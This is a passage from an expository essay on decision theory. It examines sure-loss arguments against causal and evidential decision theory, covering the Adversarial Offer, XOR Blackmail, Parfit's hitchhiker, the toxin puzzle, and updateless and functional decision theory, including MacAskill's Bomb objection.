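A defender of CDT might object that an expected loss depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, and that CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept. He knows all the rules, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

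1. On Monday he foresees that, unless he cancels, he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box.
2. He believes that this box, whichever it turns out to be, has a 0.25 chance of containing $3. Going ahead is therefore worth 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25.
3. Cancelling is worth −$0.20, so under CDT he pays.

He is then 20 cents poorer than if he had refused both offers, whatever the seller predicted. A follower of EDT refuses both and loses nothing.

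The buyer disagrees with himself because he evaluates different things on the two days. On Monday, he treats Tuesday's purchase like any other event and estimates what is in the box he will buy. On Tuesday, he estimates what is in box 1 and what is in box 2, ignoring what his choice of either would reveal. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy each box, and the seller, when wrong, always predicts that he will buy the other one. Each box then has a 1/2 chance of containing $3 and is worth 50 cents to him after its price. The box he will buy has only a 1/4 chance and is worth −25 cents. These beliefs are consistent because he tends to buy the empty box. He learns nothing between the two days and his influence over the boxes doesn't change, but CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

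The rule followed on Tuesday causes the trouble, since someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay to cancel. The seller would prefer him to refuse the cancellation, because she expects to make 25 cents from the sale and only 20 from the cancellation. The Monday offer therefore strengthens the argument against CDT without increasing the seller's expected profit.

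The seller could let the buyer purchase a box and then charge him a small fee to return it. The buyer will regret the purchase, so he would pay. But if he foresees this, he may not buy a box at all, a point that Oesterheld and Conitzer credit to Ahmed. Critics of sure-loss arguments also object when the bookmaker knows more than the bettor. The seller can easily avoid this advantage by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and never looking inside them.

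### Unpredictable buyers

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causal theorist might give, including that no one could predict the buyer well enough. But if he is sure to buy one of the boxes, a seller who guesses at random will be right half the time, and she can profit from any improvement on that. With 55% accuracy, for example, she could put in $2.10 instead of $3. A follower of CDT would still value at least one box at 5 cents or more above its price, and buyers would lose $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 on average. People are at least this predictable in some games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

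If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would find $3 at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. However, CDT never requires him to toss the coin. It allows the toss only when he values the two boxes equally, and it also allows him to break the tie alphabetically. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so CDT would forbid it, and he would go back to choosing predictably.

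Some agents cannot make themselves unpredictable. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can run it to see what it will do. A causal theorist could insist that such a program doesn't really follow CDT, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory. That reply would restrict CDT to agents nobody can predict, and nothing in the theory's definition suggests such a limit.

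### Setting the case aside or accepting the loss

Another reply is that CDT was never meant for cases involving predictors. But the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists usually treat as the case that shows what is right about their theory. If they exclude predictors, they can no longer use Newcomb's problem to support CDT. People who want advice for predictable agents would also still need a theory that provides it.

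Causal theorists could instead accept the loss and question whether it refutes CDT. They can point out that CDT's advice already changes during Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines the agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box, and afterwards it recommends taking two. Few decision theorists think this change refutes CDT, because a commitment can affect the prediction only if the agent makes it before the examination.

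EDT's advice changes in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. Before looking, a follower of EDT would pay to commit to taking one box, since the commitment is evidence that the million is there. Once she can see the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, and she takes both boxes. In both examples an event explains the change, since the causal theorist loses influence over the box and the evidential theorist learns what is in it. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday.

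The causal theorist can still use the general replies to sure-loss arguments, such as the appeal to time-slices. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that sure-loss arguments are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, and CDT is a version of that rule. It would be odd to rely on these arguments against Maximin and reject them here. The appeal to time-slices also answers only the Monday version. On Tuesday a single time-slice makes a single choice, and the causal theorist still buys a box they will immediately regret buying.

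### Repairing CDT

A causal theorist might try to revise the theory while keeping its verdict in Newcomb's problem. Requiring a ratifiable option doesn't help, because none of the three is ratifiable. If the buyer is certain of taking one box, the other looks better, and if he is certain of buying nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better. A fair coin would give him a ratifiable option in the original problem, but the seller can prevent this by filling neither box when she expects him to randomise.

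He saves the 20 cents if he chooses by policy, which means acting on Tuesday as he would have decided on Monday to act. Choosing by policy makes no difference when Tuesday's choice is the only one. It is also unclear how to apply it if his wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, answers the seller on Monday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer seem to prefer the repair that gives the buyer a range of credences. Suppose his credence that a given box contains money runs from 0.25 to 0.75. If he judges each option by its lowest expected utility in the range, each box is worth 3 × 0.25 − 1 = −$0.25, and he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better at every credence. But this rule is Γ-Maximin, under which the tennis bettor with a range of credences declines both of an ordinary bookmaker's bets and misses a sure pound. The buyer's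 best response is to use the range only where his own choice is evidence about the boxes, but he would need a reason other than saving money to be less precise there.

The remaining response is to give up the principle behind two-boxing, that one act is better than another if it does better in every state the agent can't influence. EDT, functional decision theory and several other one-boxing theories also recommend refusing the Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't insist on giving up the principle, but they call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT and conclude that the theory needs substantial change.

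### Staying undecided

In a 2021 reply, *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz agrees that buying a box would be a mistake but denies that CDT recommends it. Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes with the credences the buyer has before he deliberates. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must have the highest expected utility when the agent chooses it. On that version, the buyer can't rationally decide to buy either box or to buy nothing, so he should remain undecided.

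If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he gains 50 cents on average from whichever box he ends up with, just as he would by tossing a coin. He therefore has no reason to pay on Monday, and he earns more than a follower of EDT. If she can foresee it, being undecided between the boxes is worth −25 cents, which is worse than buying nothing, and even indecision is no longer stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better, although he could understand someone who said that none of the options is rationally permitted or forbidden. A buyer who knew that he was inclined to do something silly on Tuesday could then sensibly pay 20 cents on Monday to prevent it.

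This is a good answer to the charge of a sure loss, because that charge requires the agent's rule to approve each choice that produces the loss, and Schwarz's rule never approves buying a box. But if the seller can foresee how indecision ends, the rule doesn't help the buyer avoid the loss, because it gives him no advice when he needs it. CDT can't support the intuition that he should buy nothing, since whatever his credences are, at least one box has a higher expected utility than buying nothing.

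### Paying to switch boxes

Schwarz's answer relies on there being no stable choice on Tuesday. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a problem in which CDT's advice is stable and still costs money. A predictor has filled three boxes according to the box it expected the agent to end up with. A negative number is an amount she must pay.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
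| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time and otherwise names each of the other boxes equally often. The agent tells an assistant to take box A. The assistant then rules out C and offers to take B instead of A for $60. If a is her credence that she will stay with A, then

U(stay with A) = 70a − 70

U(pay and take B) = 70a − 60

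Paying is better by $10 at every value of a, so under CDT she pays, and becoming certain that she will pay gives her no reason to change her mind. Because the three boxes are symmetrical, she would also have paid to switch to C if she had named B first, or to A if she had named C. She pays even if she knows from the start that the assistant will make the offer. The box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, so she loses $60, and she could have had the same box for free by naming it first.

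Gallow thinks causal theorists can't blame this on poor opportunities the way they do in Newcomb's problem, because someone indifferent between A and B would refuse to pay and do better in the same environment. He still thinks CDT is right about each choice. He compares the agent's successive time-slices to herders who each act rationally but together ruin a shared pasture. None of her time-slices can bind the next, and he calls the result "an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". He accepts that anyone who says this must be more careful about using sure losses across time as arguments against other views.

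Schwarz objects to the comparison. The herders end up worse off because each cares about his own animals, but the agent's time-slices all want her to have as much money as possible. He argues that people who care only about the total good don't produce such tragedies. His own explanation is closer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor correctly expects two people to name box A first. One follows EDT and will keep it, so A contains nothing and B contains $100. The other follows CDT and will switch to B, so A contains a bill for $100 and B contains nothing. By the time the assistant makes the offer, the CDT follower already has a worse box than the EDT follower, and it is sensible for her to pay $60 to get rid of a bill for $100.

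Schwarz's explanation fits the predictions better, but only people who already accept the two-boxers' excuse will find it convincing. The three boxes always contain the same three amounts. The box the agent named contains a bill only because the predictor expected her to pay to give it up. Schwarz admits that paying $60 to exchange whichever box you picked seems odd, and he finds this case more troubling than the Adversarial Offer.

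### News from the future

Even if a fairly good predictor can take money from followers of CDT, Gallow argues in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that reliable news from the future creates no new problem for the theory. In one of his cases, an agent can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. An oracle who sees the future tells her that it will land tails. If we assume that the coin would still have an even chance of landing heads were she to bet, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25 to her, and she knowingly buys a losing bet. Gallow rejects that assumption. Her betting has no effect on how the coin lands, so we should hold the result fixed when we ask what would happen if she bet. The bet is then worth −$50, and she declines it under CDT.

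Another of his cases can't be solved this way. The agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and the white coin lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she neither wins nor loses anything. The oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails. If b is her credence that she will flip the black coin, flipping it has an expected utility of 30 − 120b. So when she is sure that she will flip the white coin, CDT favours the black one. If she then flips the black coin and the oracle is right, she loses $90.

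Most people would say she should flip the white coin because she will get tails anyway. Gallow calls this a fatalistic illusion. If she flips the white coin, the oracle was talking about that coin and told her nothing about how the black one would have landed. She has then turned down a bet with a 2/3 chance of winning $90.

A causal theorist could use this reasoning to defend the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If someone buys nothing, each box probably contains $3, and a friend who could see inside would have told him to buy one. But if he is about to buy a box, the friend would usually tell him to take the other one. The advice depends on what he was going to do, and a buyer without such a friend can't use it. Gallow thinks that CDT correctly assesses what each act would achieve in these cases, but he counts it as a fault that what CDT permits depends on what the agent expects to do.

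### XOR Blackmail

Followers of EDT refuse the Adversarial Offer, but a predictor can take money from them by sending them a letter. *Functional Decision Theory* credits this case, called XOR Blackmail, to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A householder has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. She then receives the letter, which says that the predictor sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay. (In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both".)

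We can assume that the predictor never errs, so she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay. Under EDT, paying is therefore worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so she pays. Under CDT, she uses the same credence in termites for both options, because paying doesn't remove them. Paying is then $1,000 worse whatever that credence is, so she refuses.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. The table follows people who would pay on receiving the letter and people who would refuse.

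| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, pay $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refusers | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

Payers and non-payers have termites equally often, but payers lose $990 more on average, all of it to the predictor. Being a payer only means that the letter comes when the house has no termites instead of when it does.

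The case works even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, 89% of payers receive the letter. Once someone has received it, her expected loss is about $2,100 conditional on paying and about $83,000 conditional on refusing, so she still pays under EDT.

The name "XOR Blackmail" is slightly misleading. In *termite dilemma*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky objects that the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything if the householder refuses. She pays because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites.

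The best-known way for followers of EDT to avoid its unwelcome verdict about the smoking lesion is the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, an agent who has noticed her own urge learns nothing more about the lesion from the act of smoking, so EDT permits her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help with the letter. The householder may know everything about her own inclinations, and even be nearly certain that she will pay, but refusing would still mean that she had termites, because the connection comes from the letter being true rather than from a hidden cause she could detect by introspection. EDT would stop recommending payment only if she gave paying a probability of zero, because she could then no longer calculate what paying would indicate.

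### Paying for good news

Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and some examples that support this charge don't involve a letter. Gallow imagines a follower of EDT who chooses between two boxes on behalf of an orphan called Oliver. If a predictor that is right 90% of the time expected her to take the box with less money, it put $100 in that box and $110 in the other. Otherwise it left that box empty and put $10 in the other. If she doesn't know the contents, she takes the box with less, from which she expects 0.9 × $100 = $90. If Oliver tells her what he can see inside, she will take the box with more, from which she expects, before he tells her, only 0.1 × $110 + 0.9 × $10 = $20. She would therefore let the organisers take $60 of Oliver's money to stop him from telling her, because she would still expect him to end up with $30 rather than $20. Yet whatever Oliver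 sees, he wants her to take the box with more.

Conitzer had already published a sure-loss argument against EDT in 2015, *A Dutch Book Against Sleeping Beauties who are Evidential Decision Theorists*. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake someone once or twice, and she can't remember an earlier waking. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the 2015 argument as using such a scenario to show that EDT is dynamically inconsistent. Act-state dependence arises here without an outside predictor, because what the agent decides on one waking is evidence about what she decides on another.

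*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) uses memory loss in a simpler case. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory between them. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. He sees red now, and he knows that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

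If he doesn't pay, he is 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, this might be the second round, and the light might be red only because he paid in the first. Red is then weaker evidence of tails, and his credence in torture falls to between 50% and 90%. According to EDT, he should therefore pay a dollar to make a warning light less informative, although paying does nothing to prevent the torture. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports the same accusation, but less strongly, because it requires an unusual predictor.

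They acknowledge a weak point in their argument, which assumes that seeing red now gives John more information than merely learning that he sees red at least once. Some philosophers deny this, and if they are right, John has no reason to pay under EDT. Requiring ratifiability would probably also change the verdict. XOR Blackmail doesn't have these complications, since the householder has a normal memory and would pay even after becoming certain that she will.

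### What a follower of EDT can say

The householder can answer that the comparison between $10,990 and $10,000 isn't relevant to her, because she has received a letter. The comparison covers everyone, and most refusers never receive one. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. A causal theorist will say that the payers would have had sound houses anyway, so they wasted $1,000. The householder can reply that nobody who has received the letter keeps both the $1,000 and a sound house.

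This defence is consistent with EDT and with the one-boxers' reasoning in Newcomb's problem, but it weakens their argument from earnings. In Newcomb's problem everyone faces the boxes, so there is only one population to consider. In XOR Blackmail, refusers are richer than payers among all householders but poorer among those with letters. A follower of EDT has to say why only the people with letters count, and her reason will be that they share her evidence. That reason relies on a principle about which probabilities to use, which causal theorists have never accepted.

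She can also defend her change of mind better than the buyer in the Adversarial Offer can defend his. Before the letter comes, whether she would pay is no evidence about termites, and she agrees that refusing is the better plan. Once the letter arrives, paying becomes evidence about termites, whereas nothing comparable happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday.

Still, having a reason for the change doesn't protect her money. Suppose that, before any letter arrives, a neighbour offers to intercept it for $500. The householder knows that she would pay the predictor if she read the letter, so her expected loss is $10,990 if she declines the offer and $10,500 if she accepts. Under EDT she accepts. Whether or not she has termites, she would have been $500 better off if she had declined the offer and also refused to pay the predictor. Both theories can therefore lead their followers to pay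 in advance to avoid a choice that they expect to make badly, when they could have paid nothing. Under EDT, the householder would also pay up to $990 to become someone who refuses such letters.

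## Parfit's hitchhiker: theories that advise against being their follower

The householder follows EDT when she pays to become someone who refuses letters. A follower of CDT who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor will likewise pay to become a one-boxer. In each of these examples, only one of the two theories recommends such a change, but in Parfit's hitchhiker both do.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver stops, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he can get the money. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying her once he was home would be worse for him, so he knows that he wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. Deciding to keep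 his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a higher-stakes version in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their hitchhiker is dying, and being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take her to town if she agrees to pay $1,000 from a cash machine there. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. We can assume that the hitchhiker cares only about these sums and wouldn't feel guilty about cheating her rescuer.

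Suppose she reaches town. She should keep her money under CDT, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. She should also keep it under EDT, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer. The table shows how intending to keep the money affects her prospects in the desert, if the driver recognises payers and refusers equally well.

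| | Driver reads her correctly (99%) | Driver misreads her (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Rescued, pays $1,000 | Left behind, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuser | Left behind, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, pays nothing | $990,000 |

A follower of either theory can work this out before the driver questions her. If she could sign a contract that forced her to pay on arrival, signing it would be rational under both theories, even for a fee as high as $979,010.

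The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in one of them only if it expected the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in the other. A follower of EDT who sees the million takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT would. The predictor usually foresees this, so if it is 99% accurate, she averages $11,000. If she could wear a blindfold, and the predictor took that into account, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and expect $990,000. Under EDT, she would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

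Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because they think a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. But the information harms her only because the predictor has responded to what she would do with it. Most people would accept that a person can be safer not knowing the combination to a safe if robbers know she doesn't know it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect this is because dying in the desert is more vivid than finding an empty box, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. If morality explains the difference, the intuition that one should pay is no evidence against CDT or EDT, because a hitchhiker who minded breaking her promise more than losing $1,000 would pay under both theories.

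### Self-defeating and self-effacing theories

Parfit uses his desert case to examine the self-interest theory, according to which each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. CDT and EDT take the agent's aims as given, but Parfit's categories of self-defeat also apply to them.

A theory is directly self-defeating when successfully following its recommendations makes people do worse at achieving the aims it gives them. Parfit's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the problem the arrested woman and her clone faced. In his version, two prisoners get ten years each if both confess and two years each if both stay silent. Under the self-interest theory both should confess, so each serves eight years more than if neither had.

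A theory is indirectly self-defeating when trying to follow it, or being disposed to, makes its own aims worse achieved. Parfit describes Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. Because she cares so much, she finds her work rewarding, but she also works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But to be sure of never overworking, she would have to care much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. If happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate is better off with a disposition that sometimes leads her to do what is worse for her.

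Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it tells everyone to believe some other theory. Many useful agreements require people to keep promises that they would gain by breaking. If lie detectors made deception impossible, nobody would make such an agreement with someone who thought it irrational to keep such promises. If people could become trustworthy only by changing their beliefs about rationality, the self-interest theory would recommend the change. They might have to hire hypnotists to change their beliefs and make them forget why they had wanted the change.

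CDT and EDT are indirectly self-defeating for the hitchhiker. They are also self-effacing for her if she can become a payer only by adopting a different theory. Parfit denies that either description amounts to a refutation. The self-interest theory doesn't require people to be disposed always to follow it, and it requires them to acquire another disposition if that would serve them better. Parfit compares this to the case of a patient who refuses his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and then dies, which is not the fault of the advice. He also thinks that a theory nobody should believe may still be true. He sees no reason to assume that the best theory recommends belief in itself, though it would be natural to hope so.

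Parfit also argues that if the self-interest theory tells us to believe that keeping costly promises is rational, this doesn't support the belief. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, its recommendation can't support anything. Likewise, CDT's advice to the hitchhiker to become a payer doesn't show that paying is rational. The advice has authority only if CDT is true, in which case paying is irrational.

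Parfit also argues that the self-interest theory can't be directly self-defeating for one person, because it gives him the same aim at every time. This is plausible for a theory about which acts are in fact best for him, but it doesn't extend to rules for choosing under uncertainty. The tennis bettor had the same aim throughout and successfully followed Maximin twice, yet she ended up a pound worse off than she could have been. Her case supports a more serious charge than the hitchhiker's does, since the hitchhiker who keeps her $1,000 in town loses nothing by doing so.

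### Whether a theory should recommend itself

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they point out that CDT does not. If a follower of CDT could rewrite her own dispositions, she would adopt a hybrid rather than EDT or functional decision theory. She would then take one box if the predictor examined her after the change and both boxes if it examined her before.

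Some causal theorists think this kind of inconsistency over time is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2004 paper by Simon Burgess and a 2015 conversation with James Joyce. Burgess and Joyce can point out that the agent has no influence once a predictor has finished. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses. That is partly a choice about how to use a word, and Burgess and Joyce can use it differently without contradicting themselves.

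Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for their usage. Commitments take foresight and often money, and an agent who acts as she would have committed herself to act gets the same benefits without needing either. They also ask which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow. If people who follow functional decision theory get more of what they want, it would be strange to call another theory correct and then hide its textbooks from her in case they convinced her.

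MacAskill (2019) replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the answer depends on the daughter's surroundings. If people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes and he knew the contents but she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. In practice, he would want her to use rules of thumb, since constantly calculating expected utilities would take too much time.

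The threat of burning also shows that functional decision theory can fail a simple test of self-endorsement. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude that threat as unfair, but the hitchhiker's case meets their standard of fairness, since the driver cares only about whether the hitchhiker will pay. Even in a fair case, though, the test evaluates the disposition to follow a theory, so a criticism of CDT's claims about acts needs a further premise.

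### From a rational disposition to a rational act

The philosopher David Gauthier supplied such a premise in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He contrasts straightforward maximisers, who always choose the act that is best for them, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. Suppose that people can recognise each other's dispositions and face Parfit's prison sentences. Two constrained maximisers stay silent and serve two years each. A straightforward maximiser serves ten, because everyone he meets will confess too. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser. He then infers that if a disposition is rational to have, the choices that express it are rational, even when a different choice would have been better for the person making it.

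Parfit rejects this kind of inference with an example in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The man expects the robber to kill him and his children even if he hands over the gold, since they could identify the robber's car. The police would arrive at least ten minutes too late. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to reverse its effects while the robber is there, yet what the man does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality.

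A defender of Gauthier can reply that the drugged man isn't really choosing, whereas the hitchhiker who pays in town has a clear head. Parfit answers this reply with another example. Two people live on an island, and one has become reliably disposed to carry out his threats. He forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave makes himself someone who always ignores threats and who believes that ignoring them is rational. This almost certainly ends his slavery, since neither can deceive the other. Then the master forgets the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, knowing what will follow, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition and the belief, but that the refusal was irrational because it was disastrous for the slave and better for no one.

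Gauthier later narrowed his principle, holding in his 1994 article *Assure and Threaten* that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent still expects to do better than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker in town meets this condition, since without her plan to pay she would probably be dead. The slave does not, because he was better off as a slave than he will be when the bomb explodes.

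The narrower principle gives a believable answer in both cases, but it brings the original problem back. If the slave follows it, he will give in when the master threatens him. The master can see this, so the slavery continues. The slave would then be better off adopting a less reasonable principle.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a case with neither a rescuer nor a threat. A billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner finds that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You needn't drink it to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before the time set for drinking. The contract rules out hypnosis, forgetting, and arrangements such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

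You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but by the afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking the toxin. If you foresee that you will change your mind, you don't now intend to drink it. Kavka concludes that intentions aren't fully under our control. They are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act, and the billionaire has given you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Similarly, nobody can come to believe something just because a reward is on offer.

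On Gauthier's view, you can win the money. Drinking is part of a plan that leaves you much better off than having no plan, so it is rational to drink, and you can intend to do it. An opponent will agree that people who think this way get richer, but will add that someone who drinks the toxin when the million is already in the bank makes herself ill for nothing. So the puzzle doesn't establish that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational, though it does make that claim harder to reject. A clear-headed person who believes that drinking would be irrational may be unable to intend to drink. For the same reason, it may not be enough to tell the hitchhiker that she should be disposed to pay and that paying would be irrational. She may have to stop believing that paying would be irrational before she can acquire the disposition.

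### Choosing by policy

Some theorists avoid this split by having agents choose policies rather than individual acts. An act is then rational if it belongs to the best policy, whatever it would achieve on its own. Resolute choice works this way once someone has adopted a plan. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory assesses acts by the dispositions behind them, even if the agent has made no plan. Schwarz notes that Fisher's theory and Gauthier's proposal both closely resemble functional decision theory.

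A policy theorist has to say when the policy starts. Suppose a policy version of CDT has agents choose the plan with the best causal effects, starting from their first decision. A predictor examines Anna at noon. At one o'clock she makes her first decision, whether to take one box or two. No plan starting at one o'clock can affect the examination, so she should take both. But suppose someone had offered her a peppermint at eleven. Her first decision would then come before the examination, and a plan covering both the peppermint and the boxes could influence the prediction. So she should plan to take one box, and later do so, whether or not she ate the peppermint.

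It is hard to believe that the offer of a peppermint makes this difference. The theorist could move the starting point back to a time before every choice, but would then have to say which credences the agent should use. Greene found the same difficulty in Meacham's proposal to use initial credences.

Functional decision theory avoids the question about timing by having the agent consider what would follow if its decision rule had a different output. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses three formulas to compare it with CDT and EDT. In them, a is an act, o is what the agent observes, and r is a decision rule, which assigns an act to each possible observation. E[U] is expected utility, and "do" means setting a variable from outside while leaving its causes unchanged.

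CDT: E[U | do(act = a), observation = o]

EDT: E[U | act = a, observation = o]

FDT: E[U | do(rule = r)]

The last formula leaves out the observation. The agent chooses the rule that is best overall and then acts on it, even if she has learned that it does badly in her situation. This is called updatelessness. The hitchhiker compares an expected loss of $10,990 under the rule of paying with $990,000 under the rule of refusing, so she pays even though she is already in town. MacDermott and colleagues point out that updatelessness alone explains why functional decision theory recommends taking one box when both boxes are transparent. An updateless version of CDT would also recommend this.

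Functional decision theory also uses a broader notion of dependence than CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both answers depend on the same sum. Similarly, if an agent who follows the theory knows that her twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma runs the same decision rule, she treats the twin's choice as changing with her own and stays silent.

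Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, applies the same idea using the agent's prior credences, the ones she had before her observations. Counterfactual mugging, a case Vladimir Nesov devised on the same forum, shows how much the theory can require of her. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and he explains the setup and asks for the $100.

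Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore hands over the $100. Followers of CDT and EDT would have committed to paying if they had heard about the game in time, but having seen tails, they keep their money. The hitchhiker who pays can at least say that she is alive because she is someone who pays, whereas the person who pays the mugger knows that she gets nothing in return. She can defend paying as settling a lost bet that had good terms, although she never agreed to the bet.

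### When the policy is certain to do worse

MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one with the highest utility. Functional decision theory violates this principle in a case he calls Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn him slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated his choice and put the bomb there because she expected him to take the right-hand box. She would have left the left-hand box empty if she had expected him to take it. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict his acts again.

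Functional decision theory tells him to take the left-hand box, which contains the bomb. Before the prediction is made, a rule of always taking that box would save him $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death. That risk is worth taking unless death is as bad for him as losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But he knows that if he took the left-hand box, the predictor would have made its rare error in his case, and that he could save his life by paying $100.

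A reader of the critique noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, he can follow a policy of taking that box when it is empty and the other when it holds a bomb. Even an updateless agent would then pay the $100. The objection works only if the simulation also saw the bomb.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, accepts the advice in that version. He replied that an updateless agent's policy is best in the precise sense that it has the highest expected utility by her prior credences. In his view, nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents reliably come to be in it, and we should assess agents across everything that this process could have produced. MacAskill finds prior expected utility an unconvincing standard. Someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, and has since learned that she prefers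 hummus, should surely choose hummus. Demski answers that her best policy already has her choose hummus, since a policy can respond to evidence. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb case, where the policy responds to everything the man can see and still has him take the worse box.

Schwarz's blackmail case, in which refusing to pay $1 means ruin, raises the same objection as the bomb case. One defender of functional decision theory replied that the person facing the demand may be only a hypothetical version of himself in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He accepts that a disposition to refuse would have been good to have, but denies that this matters to someone already facing ruin.

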